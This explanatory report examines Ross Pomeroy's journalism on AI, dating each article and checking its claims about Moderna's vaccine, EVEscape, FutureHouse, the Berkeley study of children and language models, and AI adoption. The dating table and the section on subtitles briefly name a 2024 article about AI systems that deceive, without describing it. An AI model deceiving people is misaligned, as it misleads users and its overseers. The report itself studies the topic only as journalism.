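# Ross Pomeroy on artificial intelligence: research uses, hype and risk

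## Who Ross Pomeroy is and what he has written about AI

Steven Ross Pomeroy is a science journalist. He edits RealClearScience, a website of science news and comment, and writes regularly for Big Think, an online magazine that brings academic and scientific ideas to general readers. Since 2023, about a dozen of his articles have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), on subjects from vaccine design to data centres' electricity use.

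Pomeroy is a generalist. According to *Ross Pomeroy*, a short profile on the longevity site Live Forever Club, he has a BA in zoology and the biological aspects of conservation from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and started at RealClearScience in 2011. The same profile lists Forbes, Scientific American, Slate and Space.com among the places that have run his work. Pacific Standard's *Ross Pomeroy* shows that he wrote for the magazine about diets as cults, guns, and why people fear terrorism more than driving.

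AI is a small part of Pomeroy's work. His Big Think author page, *Ross Pomeroy*, listed twenty entries in June 2026, going back to early 2025. Three are plainly about AI. The others include interviews with the psychologist Howard Gardner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a defence of nuclear power, a debunking of speed reading, a piece on lifelong single people and one on how alchemy gave way to chemistry. In early 2024, Big Think ran nineteen of his pieces in a row without one on AI, covering subjects such as toothpaste, love languages, syphilis and electric cars. So readers can expect the strengths and weaknesses of a good general science writer. He finds a new study or an interesting researcher, explains the work quickly, and moves on to something else the following week.

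### The outlets, and how an article travels between them

RealClearScience is part of the RealClear group of websites, the best known of which is RealClearPolitics. RealClearScience's editors select science stories from across the web and publish their own articles alongside them. Big Think began as a library of video interviews with experts and now also publishes a lot of written journalism. Freethink covers new technology and the people who build it.

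These sites have long shared material. Big Think ran some of Pomeroy's older pieces with an editor's note naming RealClearScience as the partner that supplied them. The note still appears above articles on a skeleton that quarrymen found in Germany in 1856 and on the British Interplanetary Society's plans of 1939. Later, Freethink reprinted a Big Think article of his on ChatGPT and student essays, in which the chatbot appears as a kind of calculator for writing. Anyone who searches for his views on AI will therefore find that article on both sites, and may mistake it for two articles or the reprint's date for the original's.

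Some versions of Pomeroy's work omit his name. Upworthy Science, another site that reprints science journalism, ran his article on AI and COVID vaccines as Big Think's *How AI helped make mRNA vaccines* and credited it only as a "Story by Big Think". Freethink's *Can we automate science?* is his interview with Sam Rodriques, who runs the research nonprofit FutureHouse. The questions are attributed to "Freethink" and no interviewer is named, but Big Think lists the interview on Pomeroy's author page. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site that collects news about genetics and farming, republished an excerpt on 12 December 2024 as *We are well on our way to automating science*.

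The Genetic Literacy Project version is only a three-paragraph excerpt from the introduction. It leaves out Freethink's opening paragraph, which calls stories, songs and lifelike videos "mere parlor tricks" next to the prospect of automating discovery, and begins with the next one, about a survey of scientists. It also leaves out the whole interview. Readers of the excerpt get FutureHouse's ambitions in FutureHouse's words, without Pomeroy's enthusiasm or his questions.

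### The articles on AI, with their dates

The available record of Pomeroy's writing on AI starts in 2023, and there is some indirect evidence that he wrote little or nothing on it before then. Mind Matters, a site about natural and artificial intelligence, has quoted him often enough to give him his own tag. The entries under *Ross Pomeroy*, one of which cites a Big Think article of September 2022, concern the ageing brain, the "reptilian brain" myth, cryptocurrency, stupidity and campus politics. Given its subject, the site would probably have also quoted his writing on AI if there had been much of it.

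In the vaccine article, Pomeroy writes that AI "burst into reality" in late 2022 with the launch of ChatGPT, then argues that it had already been doing more important work for years. His own coverage of AI began just after that launch, as did many other journalists'.

Big Think's author page gives no dates, and several copies of it identify articles only by subtitle. In January 2026, the page listed an interview about nuclear propulsion in space first and "AI adoption rates look weak — but the data hides a bigger story" second. By June, five newer entries had appeared above them. The list therefore runs from newest to oldest, so when another source dates one article, that date narrows the possible dates of the articles listed next to it. The evidence for dating the 2023 articles is mostly in their texts.

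| When | Subject of the article | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, after May | AI's part in making Moderna's mRNA vaccine against COVID | Mentions a Baidu announcement "in May", after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 |
| 2023, probably | ChatGPT as a calculator for writing | Follows ChatGPT's launch; no AI article in the early 2024 list |
| November 2023 | EVEscape, a model that forecasts how viruses mutate | Places the model's October 2023 paper "last month" |
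| Late 2023, probably | Children against language models | The study behind it appeared in a journal on 26 October 2023 |
| 2024 | AI systems that deceive | Position on the author page |
| 2024 | Interview with the former professional gamer Dennis Fong, partly on using AI against abuse in games | Position on the author page |
| 2024, by 12 December | Interview with Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse | "It's 2024" in the interview; date of the Genetic Literacy Project excerpt |
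| Late 2024 or early 2025 | Personhood credentials, a way to prove online that one is human | Directly after the FutureHouse period on the author page |
| Late 2024 or early 2025 | AI and the running of the power grid | Next AI entry after personhood credentials |
| 2025, probably early | AI and critical thinking | Just before an interview about a Carl Zimmer book that came out in February 2025 |
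| 2025, by December | Corporate and personal use of AI | Already on the author page at the end of 2025 |
| First half of 2026 | Data centres and the price of electricity | Absent in January 2026, at the top of the list by June |

The EVEscape article is the easiest to date because Big Think's text also describes President Biden's executive order on AI as "recent", and Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023. The date of the article on children is less certain because it is based on the date of the study it covers, by three psychologists at Berkeley. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), the first version of that study, came out in May 2023 as a preprint, a paper released before a journal has accepted it. The journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), went online that October and was printed in September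 2024. If Pomeroy worked from the preprint, his article could be some months older than the table suggests.

Big Think lists every entry from 2024 onward on Pomeroy's author page, which is good evidence that it regards him as the writer. The Upworthy Science reprint of the vaccine article omits the byline, and the text of the EVEscape article doesn't name an author, so it is less certain that he wrote those two earlier pieces.

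Whether some articles belong on this list is a matter of judgement. In 2024 Big Think also published his pieces on China's contest with the world's semiconductor companies and on robots built partly from living tissue, which are related to AI but not about it. Another article from that year may well concern AI, since its picture shows a face split by computer code, but its subtitle, a quotation about how long a person thinks about a problem, is not enough to confirm this. Big Think's index page for the subject, *ai*, had thirty entries around the turn of 2025, and only two of them, the FutureHouse interview and the piece on personhood credentials, match entries on his author page. Other contributors' articles there are not evidence of his views on AI.

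### Large language models

Several of the articles are about large language models, the kind of AI that ChatGPT runs on. These systems have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write and answer questions.

The mechanism is simple to state. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on everything else. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that really came next in the text and charges the model a penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token:

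$$\text{penalty} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 for one that gave it 0.9. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (there may be many billions) to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the system picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. After the initial training, developers turn this text predictor into a chatbot that does what its user asks by training it further on examples of helpful answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

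(The name is sometimes garbled. An article by the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* has Eunice Yiu talking about "language learning models", with the words in an editor's square brackets. She means large language models.)

Not everything that Pomeroy calls AI works like this. EVEscape, which was trained on the evolutionary history of viruses, forecasts mutations. By his account, Moderna's programs adjusted mRNA molecules so that the body would make more protein from them, and sorted laboratory results. Neither EVEscape nor Moderna's programs are chatbots. PaperQA2, the FutureHouse system in the Rodriques interview, is a mixed case. It is a language model that searches the scientific literature, reviews the results, and keeps searching until it has enough for an answer. The Berkeley psychologists tested language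 models and language-and-vision models, which handle pictures as well as words. His headlines call all of these "AI," but it would be a mistake to apply a finding about one to another. For example, a chatbot's failure to invent a new use for a household object has little bearing on whether EVEscape can forecast a virus's mutations.

### Telling his own view from a reported one

Most of the articles report other people's work, so a claim in them is often not Pomeroy's own. This report attributes a view to him only when he asserts it himself, and calls it a reported view when he quotes or paraphrases it from a researcher, a company or a paper.

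Pomeroy's writing about Moderna's vaccine mixes his own claims with reported views. In the vaccine article, he writes in his own voice that AI was "key to saving the lives of tens of millions of people". In the next sentence, he says AI was integral to making the vaccine, but attributes this to a 2022 podcast interview with Dave Johnson, Moderna's chief data and AI officer. In the EVEscape article, he repeats the claim about Moderna without attributing it to Johnson, writing that AI "is what allowed" the company to engineer the vaccine in 42 days. Critics should hold Pomeroy to the two claims he makes himself, not the one he attributes to Johnson.

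Whether a sentence names a speaker usually shows if a view is Pomeroy's or his source's, but paraphrase is harder to judge. When Pomeroy describes how Moderna's scientists used to comb through test data, he calls the job "soul-sucking" and fit for "a mindless AI algorithm". The facts came from Johnson, but the adjectives are almost certainly Pomeroy's, since Johnson's quoted remarks are about people and machines working together and are much more polite about the machines.

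Subtitles are where a reader is most likely to mistake someone else's view for Pomeroy's, because they appear directly beneath his name on the author page. In Big Think's list for 2025, the subtitle of the critical-thinking article states that "the choice rests with each individual" whether to let AI do their thinking. Those words are in quotation marks and come from someone he is quoting, though they read like a columnist's conclusion. The subtitle of the article on deceptive AI is also a quotation, as is "We can build AI scientists that are better than we are", which comes from Rodriques. The subtitle on corporate and personal AI, about a surge in personal use behind a plateau in corporate use, has no quotation marks. It can fairly be read as the article's own thesis, though editors often write subtitles.

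Pomeroy expresses fewer opinions when he interviews someone, but they are easy to spot. Rodriques does most of the talking in their conversation. At one point, Pomeroy interprets Rodriques's argument to mean that science advances by increments and not only by "Eureka!" moments, and adds "I agree with you".

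## AI as a tool for research and medicine

Pomeroy makes his best argument for AI in his 2023 vaccine article. He cites Moderna, the Massachusetts company behind one of the first COVID vaccines, as proof that AI was saving lives before ChatGPT existed.

An mRNA vaccine delivers messenger RNA to the body's cells, which use its instructions to make one of the virus's proteins, and the immune system learns to attack that protein. Pomeroy describes uses of AI at several stages of developing such a vaccine. Moderna went from making about 30 mRNAs a month for its experiments to more than 1,000. Its algorithms rewrote sequences so that cells would produce more protein from them. Other programs reviewed preclinical data (results from before human trials) that scientists used to check by eye. When COVID came, the company had a vaccine ready for human trials in 42 days.

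The argument is strongest if it credits AI for work done before 2020. Dave Johnson, Moderna's AI chief, said on an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast that a shortage of mRNA for laboratory tests was one of the big bottlenecks in the company's research when he joined. More mRNA allowed more experiments, so Moderna probably understood its technology better by the time the new virus arrived.

### How an algorithm improves an mRNA

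Cells read mRNA three letters at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. There are 61 such codons but only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several spellings: leucine has six, tryptophan only one. If $c(a_i)$ is the number of spellings for the amino acid at position $i$, the number of mRNAs that encode a protein of $n$ amino acids is

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i)$$

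The coronavirus's spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, has 1,273 amino acids. On average, about three different codons can encode each one, so roughly $10^{632}$ different mRNA strands can produce the same protein. Some of these strands break down sooner than others, and cells translate some codons more efficiently. Johnson said that Moderna's scientists "just press a button" and get a better sequence back.

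Pomeroy's other example is LinearDesign, a program from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu's researchers first described it in a preprint in April 2020, and the journal Nature published their paper in May 2023. The program looks for the sequence $r$ with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(r) = \Delta G(r) - \lambda\, n \log \text{CAI}(r)$$

Here $\Delta G$ is the energy of the strand's most stable fold, which is more negative for a tighter fold. CAI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the sequence uses the codons that human cells favour. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much codon choice matters relative to stability. Nobody could score $10^{632}$ strands one by one, so Baidu's researchers borrowed a method from computational linguistics. They treat the possible strands as branching paths and find the best path much as a program finds the most likely grammatical reading of an ambiguous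 sentence. This took 11 minutes for the spike protein. In mice, the resulting vaccines produced antibody levels up to 128 times as high as those from a conventionally optimised sequence.

The result is impressive, but antibodies in mice are far from proof of protection in people, and LinearDesign came too late to help with Moderna's vaccine. LinearDesign searches using fixed rules and doesn't learn from data as a language model does. Whether to call it AI depends partly on fashion. Johnson conceded something similar about Moderna's own algorithms, which the company "probably didn't call" AI in the early days.

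### What set the 42-day pace

The dates in the table are well documented. Those for the design and the first batch come from Gigafact, a fact-checking site, and the rest come from the vaccine's developers and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the genome's release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Chinese scientists release the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna finalises the vaccine's design | 3 |
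| 7 February | Moderna completes the first clinical batch | 28 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships it for the trial | 45 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 66 |
| 29 May | Second-phase trial begins | 140 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 343 |

The 42 days run from 13 January, when the vaccine's sequence was selected, to 24 February (Moderna, *mRNA-1273 delivered from Company’s cGMP facility in 42 days from sequence selection*, 2020). In the EVEscape article, Pomeroy mistakenly counts from the publication of the genome, about three days earlier. The difference matters for his argument because the design, including the work of algorithms that choose a good sequence, was finished before the 42 days began. Those days were spent mostly on manufacturing, testing and shipping.

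The design was quick because people had already solved the hard part. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. Barney Graham's laboratory at NIH had learned this from a different respiratory virus, RSV. According to National Geographic, a researcher in the laboratory then came back from Saudi Arabia with what everyone assumed was MERS, a dangerous coronavirus disease. It turned out to be HKU1, a mild cold virus, which gave the team another spike to study. Graham and his collaborators eventually found that swapping in two prolines, which are stiff amino acids, held coronavirus spikes in the earlier shape.

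So when the new genome appeared, the team knew what to change. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine design enabled by prototype pathogen preparedness*, report that they made the two substitutions, at positions 986 and 987, on a computer within 24 hours, without further experiments. Clinical manufacturing began within five days of the genome's release. They add that a clinical-grade protein vaccine typically takes more than a year to produce, while a nucleic acid vaccine, such as one made from mRNA, takes weeks. That difference is far larger than any time saving anyone has attributed to AI.

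NIH's *A Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) doesn't mention AI. This is weak evidence on its own, since NIH was celebrating its own scientists, not Moderna's software. Johnson's account is stronger evidence because he had every reason to play up AI, yet he attributed the rise from 30 mRNAs a month to a capacity of about a thousand to "a ton of robotic automation", digital systems and process automation, with "AI algorithms as well". He also said that Moderna built no algorithms specifically for COVID and put the vaccine through its existing pipeline as fast as it could.

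*I Was There When* (2022), the blog Eponymous Pickle's summary of Johnson's other podcast interview, describes how Moderna used AI to choose sites for its 30,000-person trial, taking into account their size and the racial mix of volunteers. Human trials took up most of the 343 days, so even a small improvement there could have saved more time than faster vaccine design. Johnson gave no estimate of the time saved.

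Pomeroy's claim that AI was "key" to saving tens of millions of lives is therefore too strong. Estimates on that scale cover all the COVID vaccines, most of which Moderna didn't make, and Pfizer's similar vaccine was authorised a week before Moderna's without Moderna's algorithms. The later claim, that AI "is what allowed" the 42 days, is wrong. Moderna's algorithms helped, but the speed came mainly from mRNA and from years of work on coronaviruses.

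### Forecasting how a virus will mutate

EVEscape, the subject of the November 2023 article, does something that people would struggle to do without AI. It forecasts which mutations will let a virus escape the antibodies that people already have. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, calculate this as a product of three probabilities:

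$$P(\text{escape}) = P(\text{virus still works}) \times P(\text{antibodies can reach the site}) \times P(\text{mutation disrupts binding})$$

The first comes from a neural network that learned which changes evolution tolerates from the proteins of related viruses. The second depends on the protein's three-dimensional shape, since antibodies attach more easily to parts that stick out. For the third, the model compares the old and new amino acids' electric charge and tendency to repel water. None of this requires blood from infected patients, which laboratories need for their tests but can't get early in a pandemic.

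Thadani and colleagues trained EVEscape only on sequences from before 2020 and then checked its predictions against what had spread by May 2023, concentrating on the part of the spike that binds to human cells. Half of the model's top predictions had appeared, and those predictions included 66% of the most common mutations. Pomeroy overstates this when he writes that EVEscape predicted "nearly all" the mutations that came to dominate. The result is still good. An earlier computer model scored 24% and 17% on the same two measures, and 46% of the top predictions from laboratory tests came true, even though those tests used antibodies collected as late as 17 months into the pandemic.

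*Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, a follow-up by members of the same Harvard group, used a stricter standard, counting a mutation only if it had appeared in more than 1,000 strains. By this measure, 33% of the original model's top predictions were correct, compared with 15% for early laboratory tests.

Pomeroy also lists Omicron among the variants that EVEscape predicted. EVEscape gave high scores to many of Omicron's individual mutations and, once someone had sequenced the variant, ranked it first among the new strains of that fortnight. That would have been a valuable early warning, but nobody could have used the model to foresee that these mutations would appear together. Omicron arrived with more than 50 mutations at once, and AIwire's *AI Tools Help Scientists Predict the Evolution of Viruses* (2025) gives it as an example of the sudden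 leaps that such models struggle to anticipate.

Pomeroy more broadly hopes that AI might keep infectious disease from ever again bringing humanity "to its knees". EVEscape's record suggests that forecasting escape mutations is of limited use early in a pandemic. Only 3% of its top predictions had appeared by December 2020, partly because few people yet had the immunity that favors escape mutations. A perfect forecast in January 2020 would have helped with later vaccines and boosters but prevented very few of the first year's deaths. Even so, CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemics, is providing up to $8 million to develop the model, according to Gavi's *Forecasting viral mutations*.

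### FutureHouse and the AI scientist

Moderna's algorithms and EVEscape each handle one step of research, but Sam Rodriques wants a machine that handles nearly all of them. In the 2024 interview, he told Pomeroy that AI scientists could understand complex science better than people and could make "really high-quality discoveries" within two to three years. He also said they would make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050.

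In a generous introduction, Pomeroy writes that FutureHouse has made "remarkable progress" and that an AI scientist, if it works, will almost certainly win a Nobel. His questions are tougher. Early on he raised an objection he expected from many biologists, that physical laboratory work is a key hurdle, and Rodriques largely accepted it. Each of FutureHouse's robots could do only one thing. Rodriques hoped for robots that could handle pipettes and load centrifuges within five years, but thought that injecting a mouse in the tail vein was far beyond any of them.

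Pomeroy also asked how an AI scientist would cope with fraudulent or mistaken papers. Rodriques answered that it could redo the analysis but couldn't tell whether something had gone wrong in the lab. When Pomeroy pointed out that language models deteriorate when trained on their own output, Rodriques replied that experiments provide an outside check.

Pomeroy was less critical of the word "superhuman". Rodriques based that description on a test in which PhD students and postdocs found fewer errors in articles by PaperQA2, FutureHouse's literature-search system, than in Wikipedia's articles on the same topics. That is a real achievement, but volunteers write Wikipedia, and summarizing known results accurately is much less than making a discovery. Rodriques himself said that AI's ideas were probably not yet as good as an expert's.

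FutureHouse has since built much of what he described. By its own account, FutureHouse (2025) released a platform of four AI agents for searching the literature and planning chemistry experiments, then combined its agents into a system called Robin. Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the results. MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* adds that a FutureHouse scientist used the agents to identify a gene that may be linked to polycystic ovary syndrome. These leads are still some way from being treatments, and they fit Rodriques's forecast that AI would master the thinking long before the lab work.

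In late 2025 the founders moved the commercial side into a company, Edison Scientific. FutureHouse now advertises that its AI scientist does in one day what takes human scientists six months. That figure comes from early users of Edison's system, Kosmos, who estimated how long the same work would have taken them. Outside scientists who checked statements from Kosmos's reports judged about 79% of them accurate, so researchers still have a lot of checking to do.

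### More ideas than anyone can test

By September 2026 there was better evidence on whether this pattern holds outside one ambitious laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported that it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. These findings support Pomeroy's enthusiasm better than the Moderna story does.

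In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved verifying the AI's output, which at the average saving would be more than an hour and three-quarters a week.

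These figures warrant some caution because the scientists estimated their own savings, Google sells the kind of product the study examines, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. But these weaknesses would mostly inflate the benefits. They give less reason to doubt the backlog, since that finding is unfavorable to a company that sells AI.

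Codreanu told Hall that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. This helps explain why AI has gone further in mathematics than in biology, the field Rodriques chose. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and gets much harder with animals. Rodriques had said much the same about his mouse two years earlier.

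A backlog would do little harm if scientists could pick out the best ideas and test those first. AI already has some influence on which ideas enter the backlog. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT and found that those exploring new directions often ask it to suggest what to investigate. Codreanu and colleagues report a tilt toward safer questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools raise individual scientists' impact but narrow the range of topics that science as a whole pursues. If that continues, more ideas will be waiting for a laboratory, and they will be more alike.

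## Whether language models can innovate, and whether AI is overhyped

AI tools that narrow the range of research topics could still turn up something new within that range. Pomeroy goes further in his article on children and language models, arguing that the models spread what people already know but "do not introduce novel ideas". His example of the airplane suits the argument well, because nobody could have learned to fly just by summarising the literature, some of which was wrong. In 1901 the Wright brothers' tests showed that a figure engineers had used for over a century to calculate lift was much too high. Pomeroy adds the qualifier "for now, at least", which has proved very important.

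### What the Berkeley study tested

The claim comes from the three Berkeley psychologists, Yiu and colleagues, who treat a language model as a cultural technology, like writing or a library, rather than asking how clever it is. Such a technology passes on what people have already worked out, which is what they mean by imitation. Imitation in this sense includes some generalising. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. Innovation means going well beyond what one has seen or heard, often by trying things out in the world.

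To compare the two, they tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but it only helps with straight lines. The stove is irrelevant. The teapot has nothing to do with geometry, but one can trace its round bottom. The imitation task used the same objects and asked which of them goes best with a compass, so the correct answer was the ruler. Choosing the most closely associated object therefore works only in the imitation task.

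The psychologists gave five language models the same problems as text. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the psychologists ran each problem six times, once for every possible order, and averaged the results.

| | Imitation task | Innovation task |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
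| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

On the innovation task, the oldest OpenAI model scored far below the 33% or so expected from random guessing, which means it was biased towards the wrong answer. According to Yiu and colleagues, the models tended to choose the ruler again.

The headline of Pomeroy's article uses the word "trounce". That is fair for most of these models but not for GPT-4, and the article itself gives the scores that show why: about 85% for the children and 76% for GPT-4. The paper also reports standard errors, which measure how far each average might be off by chance. They allow a rough check:

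$$\frac{85.2 - 75.9}{\sqrt{3.17^2 + 4.27^2}} \approx \frac{9.3}{5.3} \approx 1.7$$

Researchers usually want this ratio to reach about 2 before they call a difference statistically significant. The gap between GPT-4 and adults is more than four standard errors, and when Yiu and colleagues discuss GPT-4, they name adults as the group it falls short of. An editor, rather than Pomeroy, may have chosen the word "trounce."

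Yiu and colleagues softened their wording as the models improved. In the May 2023 preprint, written before they had tested GPT-4, they called the models "much less capable" than children and adults at finding a new tool. In the journal version, which includes GPT-4, they wrote "less capable". The preprint gave no scores for any model, so Pomeroy almost certainly worked from the journal version, and his article can't be much older than late October 2023.

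### Whether choosing among three objects tests innovation

The test covers part of innovation. The hard part of tracing a teapot is thinking of the teapot, and the experimenters had already done that. Yiu and colleagues sensibly chose this format because young children struggle to build a new tool from scratch, but it tests only whether they recognise a good idea when someone offers it. Failing probably means a model lacks something that innovation requires, but a model that passes may still never have a new idea. Likewise, the children's 85% doesn't show that they would have thought of the teapot themselves.

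A second experiment, which Pomeroy's article leaves out, comes closer to real discovery. It uses a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The name is made up so that nobody can rely on what they have read about such machines. Children have to find out which blocks are blickets and what kind of rule the machine follows. If the red and blue blocks each do nothing alone but the machine lights up with both, the rule must involve combinations, and continuing to test blocks one at a time would be a mistake.

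Four-year-olds worked this out by playing with the machine. The psychologists then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to find the right kind of rule. This is better evidence for Pomeroy's claim than the teapot, but the comparison is uneven because the children could choose their next experiment and the models could not. The paper gives no scores for this task, so readers can't tell how badly the models did.

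The results of repeating either experiment on newer models would be hard to interpret. Yiu and colleagues found that some models' answers cited the group's earlier blicket papers as their source, and the teapot example is now in plenty of training data too.

New tests have supported the same conclusion, at least until recently. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) describes work by Claire Stevenson and others in which children transferred analogies to unfamiliar settings better than language models did. The models mostly recognised patterns in familiar situations.

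### New ideas from AI in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against Pomeroy's claim. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) comes with a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

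The conjecture is about polynomials $p$ that turn a string of $n$ bits into a number between 0 and 1. The influence of bit $i$ measures how much the result changes, on average, when that bit flips:

$$\text{Inf}_i(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(p(x) - p(x^{(i)})\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. If $p$ has degree $d$ and its value varies by some fixed amount across random inputs, then by the theorem some bit has influence of at least $1/\text{poly}(d)$, no matter how many bits there are. The condition that $p$ varies is necessary. For example, if $p$ is the average of all $n$ bits, it hardly varies, because the average of many random bits is nearly always close to one half, and each bit has an influence of only $1/n^2$.

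When a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. If such a polynomial always has an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and soon predict the answer. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

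Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong, so the model had no known proof to imitate. A sceptic could still object that the answer was no surprise, since Aaronson had predicted it and says most of his colleagues never believed in the speedups that the theorem rules out.

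That objection doesn't apply to a result from later the same month. Multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and researchers have sought the lowest possible exponent ever since. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Yiu and colleagues wrote that innovation "questions the conventional wisdom that is the training corpus", and it is hard to think of a clearer example. Aaronson was also still taking in AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and of a major conjecture about the difficulty of computing polynomials.

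The claim that language models "do not introduce novel ideas" is no longer true. The psychologists' own argument holds up better because it was narrower. They asked what a system can learn from text and images alone, and suggested that machines may need more. Developers have since gone beyond text and images, including by training models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. A proof checker helps a model working on mathematics in roughly the way the blicket detector helps a child, since both show immediately when an idea has failed.

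### Pomeroy's case against the bubble

Pomeroy addresses a different kind of scepticism in his Big Think article on AI adoption. A newsletter by the site's managing editor, Johnson (2025), dates the article to the week of 9 October 2025. Investors were asking whether AI was a bubble, and Pomeroy answers that it depends on the question. He sees a strong case that some AI companies are overvalued relative to their current finances. He thinks the hype about general human-level AI and job losses has "probably" outrun the technology. But he is certain that AI won't fizzle out.

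Pomeroy's evidence for a corporate plateau starts with two reports. McKinsey, the consulting firm, reported in June 2025 that about eight in ten companies used generative AI, though he calls its effect on their profits "lackluster". According to Johnson's newsletter, just as many companies saw no significant effect. Two months later MIT NANDA, a project that develops technology for AI agents, reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The NANDA team reviewed 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. These findings suggest that many projects disappoint, but 95% is not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

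Pomeroy also writes that companies of all sizes had reduced their use of AI since June, according to the US Census Bureau. This is misleading. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* describes a marked fall among firms with more than 250 employees and milder falls among those with 50 to 249, but most American firms are smaller. Allen (2026) calculates in a note for the Federal Reserve that the overall adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Economist also saw a plateau, joking in November 2025 that GPT might stand for "Generally Paused Technology" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *How much are US firms using AI tools*, 2025).

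Some of the confusion came from the Census Bureau's question, which asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. About 7% of firms reported such use in early 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, which uses European surveys to estimate that a question about any use of AI would have yielded 34%. The bureau broadened its question late that year. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change, arguing that much of the work happens in back offices.

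Counting firms also gives a very different adoption rate from counting workers. If 90 firms have five employees each, ten firms have 500 each, and only the ten large firms use AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. In Allen's figures for late 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, but a survey of senior leaders implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had.

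### The surge in personal use

In the more hopeful half of his argument, Pomeroy says workers were ahead of their employers in using AI. He quotes MIT NANDA's finding that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at over 90% used personal AI tools regularly. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the same finding in Fortune, in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*. The 90% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because one user is enough to count a whole company. If 40% of workers at every company used a chatbot and researchers asked five people at each, they would find at least one user at $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, of companies. The NANDA team adds that almost everyone they asked used a language model in some form, but those people worked at organisations with an interest in AI.

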